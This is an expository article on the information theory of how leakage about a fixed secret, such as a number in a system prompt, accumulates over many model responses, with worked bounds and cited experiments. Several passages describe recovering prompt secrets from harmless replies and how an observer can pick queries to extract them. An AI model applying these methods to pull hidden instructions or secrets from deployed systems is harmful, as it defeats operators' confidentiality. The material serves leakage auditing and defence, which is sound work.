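# How leaked information about a fixed hidden variable in a model accumulates over repeated samples and queries

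## Background: a hidden variable that stays the same while a model answers

A language model often works with something its users cannot see, such as a password in the text it has received or a habit left by training. Information leakage is what an outsider can learn about this hidden variable from the model's ordinary output. A single response may reveal very little, but the variable stays the same from one response to the next, so an outsider who can keep asking can collect many faint clues about it. Information theory, the mathematics of measuring uncertainty, is used to study how these clues combine. How they combine matters because a limit on what one response reveals may be easy to prove but of little use for limiting what a thousand responses reveal together.

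Suppose a model answers the public on behalf of a company. Its system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, contains the number 4071 and an order never to reveal it. The model supplies recipes and sample invoices on request but refuses to give the number. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models in roughly this position and recovered secret digits from their replies to harmless requests, though all eight refused direct requests for the number. The number can leak without appearing in a reply if the model fills in a sample invoice slightly differently with 4071 in its prompt than with 8826, for instance by avoiding the protected digits.

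The hidden variable, X, is whatever the observer wants to learn, here the four-digit number. The internal state, S, is everything fixed inside the system that shapes its responses, namely the full system prompt and the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training). X is one part or function of S. If the observer only wants to know whether the number is even, X is just that fact, and the rest of the number belongs to the remainder of S. A response, Y, is one output the observer sees, and n responses together are Y1 to Yn. A persistent observer collects many responses produced under the same X and interprets them together.

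X is already set in the prompt, so the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty about it. Before any response arrives, the observer can only assign probabilities to the values X might have. If the operator picked four digits at random, there are 10,000 equally likely values.

### Bits of uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is at the start:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

The sum runs over all possible values x, and the result is the average uncertainty about X in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the random four-digit number, the formula gives log2 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If the operator were more likely to choose birth years, the uncertainty would be lower, even if every number remained possible.

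After a response, some uncertainty is usually left. Conditional entropy is the average amount left:

H(X|Y) = −Σ P(x,y) log2 P(x|y)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A response that showed only whether the number was even would carry exactly 1 bit and leave 12.3 bits of uncertainty. Since the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative, no response or collection of responses can carry more than H(X). An equivalent formula is I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log2 [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))], which appears in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2021), a study of how leakage grows over repeated noisy observations. The formula compares how often a value and a response occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they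 are independent, the mutual information is zero.

A persistent observer also needs to know what a second response is worth once the first is in hand. That is conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y2|Y1) = H(X|Y1) − H(X|Y1,Y2)

I(X;Y2|Y1) is the average number of bits of information about the hidden variable X that the second response gives someone who has already read the first. It can differ from I(X;Y2), the average for someone who hasn't read the first response.

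The last definition concerns how responses relate to one another. They are conditionally independent given X if

P(y1, …, yn | x) = P(y1|x) × … × P(yn|x)

Once X is known, the responses carry no further information about one another. An observer who does not know X will usually see them as related, because they share a cause. The responses are not always independent given X, however. For example, the system prompt might also contain an instruction to write gloomily that the observer does not know about. That instruction would affect every response, as the number does, so knowing the number would not be enough to make the responses independent.

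Mutual information depends on how X and Y vary together and on nothing about the person reading. Any guess G that a reader works out from Y satisfies I(X;G) ≤ I(X;Y), because processing a response cannot put into it information about X that was not there. This holds for a human reader, for a statistical test and for another language model, with no limit on computing power. (A reader who already has some side knowledge Z about X faces the same limit with I(X;Y|Z) in place of I(X;Y).)

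Actual readers often extract less information than the limit allows. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) had models write stories with a secret word in the prompt, then showed a second model two stories and asked which one went with a given word. On stories by DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek itself chose correctly 78% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 87% of the time, although the stories held the same information for both. A successful attack therefore shows only the minimum amount of leakage, and a failed one doesn't rule out more.

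### The running example

A small example is enough for most of what follows. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each response has a bit Y, which is 1 with probability 0.6 if X is 1 and 0.4 if X is 0. X might be which of two system prompts the operator installed, and Y might record whether a reply opens with a greeting.

The leakage of one response takes a few lines. Overall, Y is 1 with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. Mutual information is the same in both directions, which means it can also be computed as H(Y) − H(Y|X), and here that is the easier route. Once X is known, Y is a coin with a 60/40 tilt. The entropy of a tilted coin is h(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2 (1−p), and h(0.4) = 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971. Therefore

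I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

On average, one response Y reveals 0.029 bits about X, about a thirty-fourth of the single bit there is to learn. Even so, an observer who guesses that X equals Y is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The figure is small partly because it averages gains and losses. With probability 0.6, the response matches the true value and raises the observer's probability for that value from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of log2 1.2, or 0.263 bits. With probability 0.4, it does not match and lowers the true value's probability to 0.4, a loss of 0.322 bits. Weighting the gain and loss by their probabilities gives 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

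Further responses in this example are separate tosses of the same biased coin, so they are independent given X but not unconditionally. If the first response is a 1, the chance that the second is also a 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This slight correlation comes entirely from the shared X, and over enough responses it lets an observer become nearly certain of the value of X.

If the system instead draws a new X before every response, each response still leaks 0.029 bits, but only about the bit drawn for that response. After a thousand responses, the observer is almost as uncertain about each of the thousand bits as before seeing any responses.

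### What "fixed" requires

X must have a value before the first response, and the system must keep that value for every response. Where could the value physically be?

In an ordinary language model, a hidden variable has to sit in the weights or in the text the model processes, including any text that the surrounding software stores and feeds back in. Such a model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, when the weights are held constant, the tokens processed so far determine the model's state, the state determines a score for each possible next token, and a selection step, often random, picks one. Two runs with the same weights and the same tokens are therefore in the same state, so a hidden variable can't differ between them.

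The number 4071 is a fixed hidden variable because it is in the system prompt, and it stays the same in every conversation that begins with that prompt until the operator edits it. A trait in the model's weights is also fixed, and lasts longer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompts nor the training text. Such a value is the same for every user, so an observer can pool responses from unrelated conversations until someone retrains the model.

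### A word the model only says it has chosen

When a user asks a model to think of a word and keep it secret, the model may say it has one even though no word is fixed. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model playing twenty questions never commits to an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

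Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this point as a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply depends only on the visible conversation so far, with some randomness allowed. In Hangman, the host should pick a secret word and then answer each guessed letter truthfully. Suppose two words still fit the conversation, and the player guesses a letter that appears in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so even a randomized agent has the same distribution over replies, and that distribution cannot always give the right answer in both. The agent can avoid this problem by writing the word into the conversation, but then the word is no longer secret.

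The theorem needs a qualification. A host with no private memory could answer every guess as though the secret were the alphabetically first word that fits the transcript. That word stays first after each answer, so the host in effect plays the whole game with one word, even though many words fit the transcript. The proof does not cover this host because it assumes that the same transcript could go with two different true secrets. But the word is fixed by the host's rule, which for a language model means the weights, so the same opening would lead to the same word in every game. It remains true that a choice that varies from run to run, and is recorded nowhere the model can read, cannot control later replies, and this narrower claim is the one that matters for leakage.

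To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of Hangman and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible conversation, and in 82% to 98% when the software kept their hidden reasoning from turn to turn. Failing the test is weak evidence that a model has no fixed word, since it might have one and deny it. The result is persuasive because the same models usually confirmed their word when their reasoning was kept. The results were less clear in a second task, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Qwen3 32B stayed at or below 20% on that task with every kind of memory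 tested.

The same researchers found the failure in a commercial product, Google's Gemini 3, which in November 2025 showed users a summary of its reasoning. According to the summary in one game, Gemini chose the word GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and the new summary gave the word as JUNGLE. Both words have six letters, which is consistent with the model having little to go on except the printed row of blanks.

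If a player has a number from one to ten in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" to "is it one?", "is it two?" and so on must add up to 1. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking each of 17 models each question 200 times. Seven models never said yes. A version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but this looks like luck, because the same model's total was 2.18 when the range was one to three and 0.08 when it was one to twenty.

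In the cleanest comparison, Shkolnikov showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same state, but the models' later reports of their choice were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated which option was the secret, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. So the models could retain a secret, but they had none to retain in the first condition.

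Whether a private choice persists therefore depends on the software around the model, and that software has been changing. Baldelli and colleagues assumed that chat systems discard hidden reasoning between turns, and OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, describes the same arrangement. Anthropic's newer Claude models can keep their reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each reply comes with an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning, which the user never sees in raw form. If the developer's code sends this copy back with the next request, the reasoning stays in the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. A word that such a model picks in its reasoning on the first turn can then be as fixed as the number in a system prompt. However, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if the developer switches from Fable to Opus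 during a game, the word is unavailable until the developer switches back. Each new game also brings a new choice, so an observer who wants many responses under the same word has to branch them all from one conversation.

Without a record of this kind, there is no secret about which leaked information could accumulate. Given the conversation so far, the mutual information between the supposed secret and each new reply is zero. An observer who asks a thousand times which number the model chose will instead learn about the model's preference among numbers, which is in the weights and was there before anyone asked. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the models that did say yes had a marked preference for seven.

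## The chain rule, and when single-response leaks can be added up

Suppose X stays fixed, as the number in a system prompt does, and an observer collects a thousand responses that each leak 0.029 bits on their own. In the running example, the observer can learn at most one bit in total, so multiplying to get 29 bits gives the wrong answer. An exact rule for combining leaks holds in every case, but it uses different quantities from the single-response leaks. Adding up the single-response leaks gives an upper limit on the total, and only under certain conditions.

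### The chain rule

Take two responses. The observer's uncertainty starts at H(X), falls to H(X|Y1) after the first response and to H(X|Y1,Y2) after both. The total reduction is one drop plus the other:

I(X;Y1,Y2) = [H(X) − H(X|Y1)] + [H(X|Y1) − H(X|Y1,Y2)] = I(X;Y1) + I(X;Y2|Y1)

The two H(X|Y1) terms cancel, and that is the whole proof. For n responses the same cancellation gives

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) = I(X;Y1) + I(X;Y2|Y1) + … + I(X;Yn|Y1,…,Yn−1)

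This is the chain rule of mutual information. It is an identity, so it holds however the responses are produced. They may be copies of one another, share a hidden cause, or answer questions that the observer chose during the exchange. Each term, or increment, is the average information about X that a response adds to all the earlier ones. No increment is negative, because extra data cannot raise the average uncertainty about X.

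The responses can enter the sum in any order. The total stays the same, but each response's increment may change. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) applies the chain rule to an eavesdropper who cannot read encrypted messages but can see the size, direction and timing of their packets. The total leakage is what the sizes reveal, plus what the directions add once the sizes are known, plus what the timings add once both are known. How the total is divided can be arbitrary. If a company's software stores a reply and sends the identical text twice, the copy that comes first in the sum accounts for all the information the text reveals, and the other adds nothing.

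The chain rule is hard to apply in practice because the thousandth increment depends on the joint behaviour of a thousand responses, which nobody can measure directly for text. The leak of a single response, I(X;Yi), is much easier to estimate, so it would be convenient if the single-response leaks could replace the increments.

### Proof of the sum bound

They can, as an upper limit, if the responses are conditionally independent given X. The proof has four steps.

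1. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the total equals H(Y1,…,Yn) − H(Y1,…,Yn|X).
2. Once X is known, the responses are independent, and the entropies of independent quantities add. The total is therefore H(Y1,…,Yn) − Σ H(Yi|X).
3. The joint entropy H(Y1,…,Yn) is at most Σ H(Yi). For two responses it is H(Y1) + H(Y2|Y1), and knowing Y1 cannot raise the average uncertainty about Y2. The same reasoning covers longer lists.
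4. The total is therefore at most Σ [H(Yi) − H(Yi|X)], and each bracket is I(X;Yi).

The result is the sum bound:

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ I(X;Y1) + … + I(X;Yn)

Only step 2 uses conditional independence. *A Tunable Measure for Information Leakage* (2018) takes a shorter route for two responses, starting from the chain rule and using the fact that I(X;Y2|Y1) ≤ I(X;Y2) under the same condition. This inequality means that reading one response never makes the next one more informative about X on average.

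### The gap is redundancy

Step 3 is the only place where the proof gives anything away, so the gap between the sum and the true total is exactly the amount lost there:

Σ I(X;Yi) − I(X;Y1,…,Yn) = Σ H(Yi) − H(Y1,…,Yn)

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the responses, which measures how much they overlap with one another and does not include X. For two responses, it is I(Y1;Y2). A worked solution for Stanford's information theory course, *EE376A*, derives I(X;Y1,Y2) = 2I(X;Y1) − I(Y1;Y2) for two equally noisy observations of X. Two such observations that are independent given X therefore provide at most twice as much information about X as one.

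In the running example, two responses agree with probability 0.52, so their overlap is 1 − h(0.48), or 0.0012 bits. Adding the two leaks gives 0.0581 bits, and subtracting the overlap leaves a true total of 0.0569. This correction is very small, but it grows with the number of responses because every pair overlaps a little, and ten responses form 45 pairs. For ten responses, the sum is 0.290 bits and the true total is 0.247.

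The equation changes if the responses are not independent given X. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) gives the general form, in which the sum of the single-response leaks minus the joint leak equals the responses' total correlation minus their total correlation given X. The total correlation given X is zero exactly when the responses are independent given X. Otherwise it can exceed the unconditional total correlation, and then the responses together reveal more about X than the single-response leaks add up to.

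### Why later responses add less

Suppose the observer repeatedly sends the same query under one prompt, and the model draws fresh randomness each time. Given X, the responses are then independent and identically distributed, so no increment is larger than the one before it.

The proof starts by writing the next increment in terms of the next response:

I(X;Yn+1|Y1,…,Yn) = H(Yn+1|Y1,…,Yn) − H(Yn+1|X)

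H(Yn+1|Y1,…,Yn) measures how unpredictable the next response is to someone who remembers the earlier ones, and H(Yn+1|X) measures how unpredictable it is to someone who knows X. (Strictly, the second term should be H(Yn+1|X,Y1,…,Yn), but the two are equal when responses are conditionally independent given X.) The information the next response adds about X is therefore exactly the amount by which knowing X would reduce that response's unpredictability. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization*, build their theory on this link between learning about a hidden input and predicting the next output.

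H(Yn+1|X) is the same for every n, since the model answers the same query in the same way each time. So the increment can rise only if H(Yn+1|Y1,…,Yn) rises, and it can't. Forgetting Y1 never reduces average uncertainty, which means

H(Yn+1|Y1,…,Yn) ≤ H(Yn+1|Y2,…,Yn) = H(Yn|Y1,…,Yn−1)

The equality holds because any n of the responses have the same joint distribution as any other n. The right-hand side is the corresponding term of the previous increment, which completes the proof. Repeated sampling therefore has diminishing returns, in the sense that each new response adds no more information about the hidden variable than the one before it.

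In the running example, the first three increments are 0.0290, 0.0279 and 0.0268 bits. The drop from the first to the second is 0.0012 bits before rounding, which equals the overlap I(Y1;Y2) computed above. In general, the drop from one increment to the next is I(Yn+1;Yn+2|Y1,…,Yn). As long as two future responses would still help to predict each other, there is more to learn about X, and the second will add less on average than the first. Gorle and Weissman prove a similar result for a random number of observations, whose average can vary smoothly so that they can take derivatives. They show that the gain from further observation shrinks at a rate equal to the dependence that remains between two further observations.

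The theorem is about averages over all possible histories, so particular histories can break the pattern. Suppose the first response is a 1 and the second a 0. They cancel, which returns the observer to even odds, and the third response again leaks 0.0290 bits, more than the second did. After two matching responses, the third leaks only 0.0248 bits. The average, weighted by how often each history occurs, is 0.0268 bits.

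Diminishing returns can also set in very slowly. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) includes a numerical experiment in which the hidden variable is a plus or minus sign and each observation is a noisy view of it. With heavy noise, the increments stay almost constant at first. They must eventually approach zero because their sum can't exceed H(X). But when a model leaks faintly, redundancy is unlikely to reduce the total much early on. In the running example, the plain sum is still only about 18% too high after ten responses.

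If the observer sends different queries, the increments can rise, because a later query may be more informative than an earlier one. A request for a recipe might reveal almost nothing about the number in the prompt, and a later request for a sample invoice might reveal a good deal. But if the responses are still independent given X, adding a given observation to a larger collection never gains more, on average, than adding it to a smaller part of that collection, as Krause and Guestrin (2012) prove in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*. The invoice therefore reveals at most as much, on average, after the recipe as it would have alone. If the order of the queries is random, the average increments do fall, by a theorem in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019).

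### The smaller of two limits

Under conditional independence the total has two limits, the ceiling H(X) and the sum, and it obeys whichever is smaller:

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ min { H(X), Σ I(X;Yi) }

In the running example, the sum is 0.988 bits after 34 responses and 1.017 after 35. From the 35th response onward, it exceeds the one bit there is to learn, so it is no longer a useful bound. The true total at that point is only about 0.61 bits, so the observer is still some way from certainty, which the bound does not show.

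Wu and colleagues call the sum bound "weak" because the sum generally grows without limit as responses are added, while the total leakage has a ceiling. Their own results concern how fast the total approaches that ceiling, which requires different mathematics. The sum bound works best early on, when there are few responses or each leaks very little, and the leaks have had little chance to overlap.

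### Two misreadings

Conditional independence does not guarantee that the leaks add exactly. In deriving a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs, Kaneko and Baldwin (*Bits Leaked per Query*, 2025) write that because the signals are conditionally independent and identically distributed given the target T, the chain rule makes the total leakage equal to N times the leakage of one query. The chain rule does not imply this equality. In the running example, the equality would mean that a hundred responses reveal 2.9 bits about a one-bit variable.

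With repeated sampling, the total leak from two or more responses equals the sum of the single-response leaks only if nothing leaks. The probability that two responses both equal y is the average of P(y|x)² over the possible values of X. If the responses were independent, it would be the square of the average of P(y|x), which is smaller unless P(y|x) is the same for every x. So if X affects the responses at all, they are dependent, their information about X overlaps, and the total leak is less than the sum.

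The mistake may come from switching between two set-ups. Earlier in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin assume that each query comes with a fresh, independent pair of signal and target. The total is then exactly N times the single leak, but it is information about N different targets, and their later derivation uses it as information about one. Their K-ary lower limit, which covers a target with K possible values, still holds after the correction because it requires only that the total be at most N times the single leak, which the sum bound guarantees.

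Leaks from single responses can add exactly when the queries differ. Suppose one response shows only whether the first digit of a random four-digit number is even, and another shows only whether the last digit is even. Each leaks 1 bit, and together they leak 2. The two responses are independent even for someone who doesn't know the number, so there is no overlap to subtract.

The other misreading is to treat a per-response bound as a bound on the total. Suppose an operator proves that no single response reveals more than 0.01 bits about the four-digit number, which has about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. If the responses are conditionally independent, a hundred of them reveal at most 1 bit. After 1,329 responses, the summed bound exceeds the number's full uncertainty, so it no longer rules out that the observer knows the whole number. To guarantee at most 1 bit over a million responses this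 way, the operator would need a per-response bound of a millionth of a bit. Without conditional independence, the operator can't add up the per-response bounds. The proof limits each I(X;Yi), but the total is the sum of the increments, and an increment can be larger than the corresponding single-response leak.

### What the sum bound assumes

The sum bound on what an observer learns about one fixed secret depends on three premises, all of which can fail in ordinary use of a language model.

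All the responses must concern the same X. If the operator replaces the number every night, pooling Monday's responses with Tuesday's doesn't help the observer learn either number, and each replacement adds to the total amount there is to learn. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a line of AI agents, each of which holds its own independent secret and passes its output to the next. It also uses the chain rule, but sums over the secrets, not over repeated responses, so the total doesn't show how much a persistent observer learns about any one secret.

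The responses must be conditionally independent given X. This excludes responses that share some other hidden cause, such as the unseen instruction to write gloomily or the same random seed. It also excludes successive replies within one conversation, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next. Separate conversations with fresh randomness are independent given the whole internal state S, but not necessarily given X alone. Since X is part of S, the sum of the single-response leaks about S is still an upper limit on what the responses reveal about X. That limit may be very loose, because a single reply can reveal a lot about a long system prompt and almost nothing about four digits in it. When the responses are not conditionally independent given X, the total leak about X can be larger or smaller than the sum of the single-response leaks about X. Kontoyiannis and Lucena,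 in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, give cases where correlated observations reveal more than conditionally independent ones of the same quality.

The observer must also fix the queries in advance. The list can be written beforehand or drawn at random, as long as it doesn't depend on X or on any response. If the observer bases the next query on an earlier response, the next response depends on the earlier one even when X is known, and step 2 of the proof fails. The chain rule still holds, but each increment has to be bounded in some other way.

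Krause and Guestrin show that, because of diminishing returns, an observer can choose good queries in advance with a simple method. The observer builds the list one query at a time, always adding the query with the largest expected increment given those already on the list. If the responses are conditionally independent, the list yields at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the information in the best possible list of the same length. The method requires knowing in advance how the responses depend on X, which someone with a copy of the model could estimate by trying it with different values of X in the prompt.

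## The ceiling on total leakage and how fast it is approached

The total leakage can level off below H(X), because the model may respond in exactly the same way under two different values of X.

### Values that no number of responses can separate

In *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini consider an attacker who watches many independent runs of a system while the secret stays fixed, then makes a single guess. They group indistinguishable secrets into classes, where x and x′ are indistinguishable if P(y|x) = P(y|x′) for every response y.

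Let C be the class that contains X. The responses depend on X only through C, so

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) = I(C;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ H(C)

With enough responses, the total leakage gets arbitrarily close to this limit. The share of responses equal to y converges to P(y|x), and any two classes differ in at least one of these probabilities, so the shares eventually identify the class. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, prove that the total converges to the entropy for any finite or countably infinite set of distinguishable values. If that entropy is infinite, the total grows without limit.

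Suppose the four-digit number in the system prompt leaks only because the model avoids its digits when filling in sample invoices, and the digits' order and repetition have no effect. Then an observer cannot distinguish 4071 from 1740 or from the other 22 arrangements of the same digits. The 10,000 possible numbers fall into 385 classes, one for each set of digits. Once the observer knows the set, an average of 4.8 bits of uncertainty remains, so the ceiling is 8.5 bits rather than the full 13.3. Boreale and colleagues show that, when all values are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess tends to the number of classes divided by the number of values. Here it rises from 0.01% toward 3.85%.

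The classes depend on the query. If a different query leaks whether the first digit is even, it separates 4071 from 1740, and the ceiling is higher for an observer who uses both queries. Two values remain indistinguishable only if no query the observer can send separates them.

Boreale and colleagues apply the idea to a 1,024-bit cryptographic key. Their attacker measures how long a device takes to process random messages that the attacker cannot see. They assume that, for a given message, the time depends only on how many of the key's bits are 1. Keys therefore fall into 1,025 classes, so even unlimited measurements multiply the chance of guessing the key by at most 1,025, which they count as about 10 bits of leakage. The average leakage, measured by mutual information, has a lower ceiling of about 6 bits, because the number of 1s in a random key is usually close to 512. If the positions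 of the 1s also affected the time, even slightly, the classes would split and the ceiling would rise.

Exact equality of this kind is probably rare in language models. If two system prompts differ in one digit, the model will usually assign slightly different probabilities to some response. For most secrets in a prompt, the ceiling is therefore likely to be H(X), and any protection has to come from total leakage approaching it slowly.

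### The rate of approach

From here on, treat each class as a single value, so that every pair of values is distinguishable and the ceiling is H(X). The shortfall is the uncertainty that remains after n responses, H(X) − I(X;Y1,…,Yn). For a finite set of values and repeated sampling of one query, it shrinks exponentially:

lim −(1/n) log2 [H(X) − I(X;Y1,…,Yn)] = min C(Px, Px′)

The limit is for n going to infinity, the minimum is over all pairs of different values, and Px is the distribution of a response when X = x. C is the Chernoff information, a distance between two response distributions:

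C(P,Q) = −min log2 Σ P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ)

This minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, so the distance is zero, and 0 if they have no response in common, so the distance is infinite. If no two values share a possible response, the first response reveals X.

Wu and colleagues proved this theorem along with versions for several other measures of leakage. The journal version, *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), credits the result for mutual information to Kanaya and Han's *The asymptotics of posterior entropy and error probability for Bayesian estimation* (1995). The newer result is that the other measures approach their own ceilings at the same rate. For maximal leakage, a worst-case measure, the ceiling is the logarithm of the number of classes,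 or 8.6 bits in the example of the avoided digits. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, by Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, shows that the same rate holds for a broad family of measures defined by a list of axioms. The choice of measure affects the ceiling, but the exponent is the same for all of these measures.

In the running example, Y is 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.4, depending on X. By symmetry the best λ is ½, the overlap is 2√(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.9798, and the Chernoff information is 0.0294 bits, so in the long run the shortfall halves about every 34 responses. The Chernoff information is close to the 0.0290 bits that a single response leaks only because X has two equally likely values and the distributions of Y under them are similar. In other cases the two numbers can be far apart.

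### The proof by counting frequencies

Wu and colleagues first proved the theorem using the method of types, which replaces the sequence of responses with a table of how often each response occurred.

1. Given X, every ordering of the same responses is equally likely, so the observer loses nothing by keeping only the table. If a response can take k values, n responses can produce at most (n+1)^k different tables. This number grows much more slowly than an exponential.
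2. Suppose a table shows the shares P. When X = x, the probability of that table is 2^(−nD(P‖Px)), up to a factor of at most (n+1)^k. Here D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log2 [P(y)/Q(y)] is the relative entropy, which is zero only if P and Q are the same.
3. A table leaves real uncertainty only if at least two values of X could plausibly have produced it. Its contribution to the shortfall is therefore roughly the probability that it arises under the value with the second-best fit.
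4. Since there are relatively few tables, the largest contribution determines the exponent. It comes from the table that fits two values equally well and fits both as closely as possible. The relative entropy from this table to either value is the Chernoff information of the pair.

Steps 3 and 4 give an upper limit on the shortfall. Keeping only the worst table's contribution gives a lower limit. The two limits have the same exponent, which establishes the rate. In the running example, the worst table is half 1s and half 0s, and its relative entropy from a 60/40 coin is again 0.0294 bits.

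The proof gives the right exponent, but Wu and colleagues warn that its upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate n. In the running example, the true shortfall after 100 responses is 0.083 bits, while the bounds are 0.0000000005 and 196,000 bits, although X has only one bit of entropy. The upper bound doesn't fall below one bit until after the thousandth response.

### How the total grows in the running example

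Haussler and Opper give a simpler limit that holds for every n. (They credit Alfréd Rényi with the earlier discovery that the approach is exponential.) If X has m possible values, then

H(X) − I(X;Y1,…,Yn) ≤ (m − 1) ρ^n / ln 2

where ρ is the largest value of Σ √(P(y|x)P(y|x′)) over all pairs of values. This is the overlap from before with λ fixed at ½. For symmetric pairs like the one in the running example, the limit shrinks at exactly the Chernoff rate. For other pairs it may shrink more slowly, but never at less than half that rate.

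The table compares the exact figures for the running example with the sum bound and with this limit. All entries are in bits.

| Responses | True total | Sum bound | True shortfall | Haussler and Opper's limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| 35 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 2.90 | 0.083 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 5.81 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

At 10 responses, Haussler and Opper's limit on the shortfall is uninformative, unlike the sum bound, because it exceeds the one bit there is to learn. It becomes informative soon afterwards and tightens as responses accumulate. An operator who wants to show that a system leaks little needs an upper bound on the total, such as the sum bound. The limit on the shortfall is useful to an auditor who wants to show that the system leaks a lot, because it implies that 100 responses reveal at least 0.81 bits.

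A decade before Wu and colleagues, Boreale and colleagues applied the same counting technique to the chance of a wrong guess instead of mutual information. They proved that this chance also approaches its limit exponentially. Their simplest formula for the rate uses only the summed absolute difference δ between the two closest response distributions. When the classes have equally likely best guesses, any rate below δ²/(8 ln 2) is achievable. In the running example, δ is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.0289, close to the Chernoff information of 0.0294.

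Their explicit bound is loose for the same reason as the bounds of Wu and colleagues. One of their examples is Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it among users at random. With 20 honest users, corrupt members detect the true sender with probability 0.468 and each of the others with probability 0.028. The bound guarantees an error below 1% after 1,000 messages from the same sender. But a direct calculation, which adds up the chances that each of the 19 innocent users looks at least as suspicious as the sender, gives an error below 1% after 25. A system designer who assumed an attacker needs 1,000 messages would greatly overestimate the protection Crowds gives, because the bound only shows that 1,000 are enough.

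### Why the closest pair of values sets the tail

When the hidden variable has more than two possible values, each pair of values has its own Chernoff information, and the shortfall is roughly a sum of terms that shrink at different rates. After enough responses, the slowest-shrinking term dominates. It belongs to the pair with the most similar response distributions, which the observer still confuses long after ruling out the other values.

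The slowest term may be a poor guide to early growth. Suppose the running example has a third system prompt, as likely as the other two, under which Y is 1 with probability 0.61. The ceiling is now log2 3, or 1.585 bits. Distinguishing the 0.4 prompt from the other two provides 0.918 bits, and the observer learns nearly all of that within a few hundred responses. Distinguishing 0.60 from 0.61 is much harder. After 1,000 responses, the total is only about 0.97 bits, and in the long run the shortfall from the ceiling halves about every 13,000 responses. This system leaks more than half of the secret quickly, but someone who looked only at the rate in the theorem would conclude that it leaks very slowly.

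A value's prior probability doesn't affect the exponent, so even a very unlikely value can determine it. Boreale and colleagues construct a program with a two-bit secret, in which one value has a probability of one in a billion and behaves almost exactly like a common value. Their formula guarantees a rate of only about 0.00000000004 per run if they count this value, but 0.18 if they let the attacker ignore it. Ignoring it adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of error, which after 350 runs is within about 1% of two in a billion.

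A random four-digit number has about 50 million pairs of possible values, and the pair with the most similar response distributions sets the rate at which total leakage approaches its ceiling. An operator who wants to know what an observer learns from a few hundred responses therefore needs the response distribution for every possible value.

### A secret that comes out all at once

So far, each response has shifted the odds a little, but a language model can also occasionally disclose the whole secret. Suppose the prompt contains a random 20-bit password, one of about a million equally likely values. Each response has an independent 0.001 chance of stating the password, and all other responses carry no information about it.

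One response leaks 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 bits on average, which is less than in the running example. The observer knows the secret after n responses unless all of them were uninformative, which happens with probability 0.999^n. Therefore

I(X;Y1,…,Yn) = 20 (1 − 0.999^n)

After 1,000 responses, total leakage is about 12.6 bits, while the sum bound is 20 bits. The sum bound is higher because it also counts repeated disclosures, though only the first gives the observer new information.

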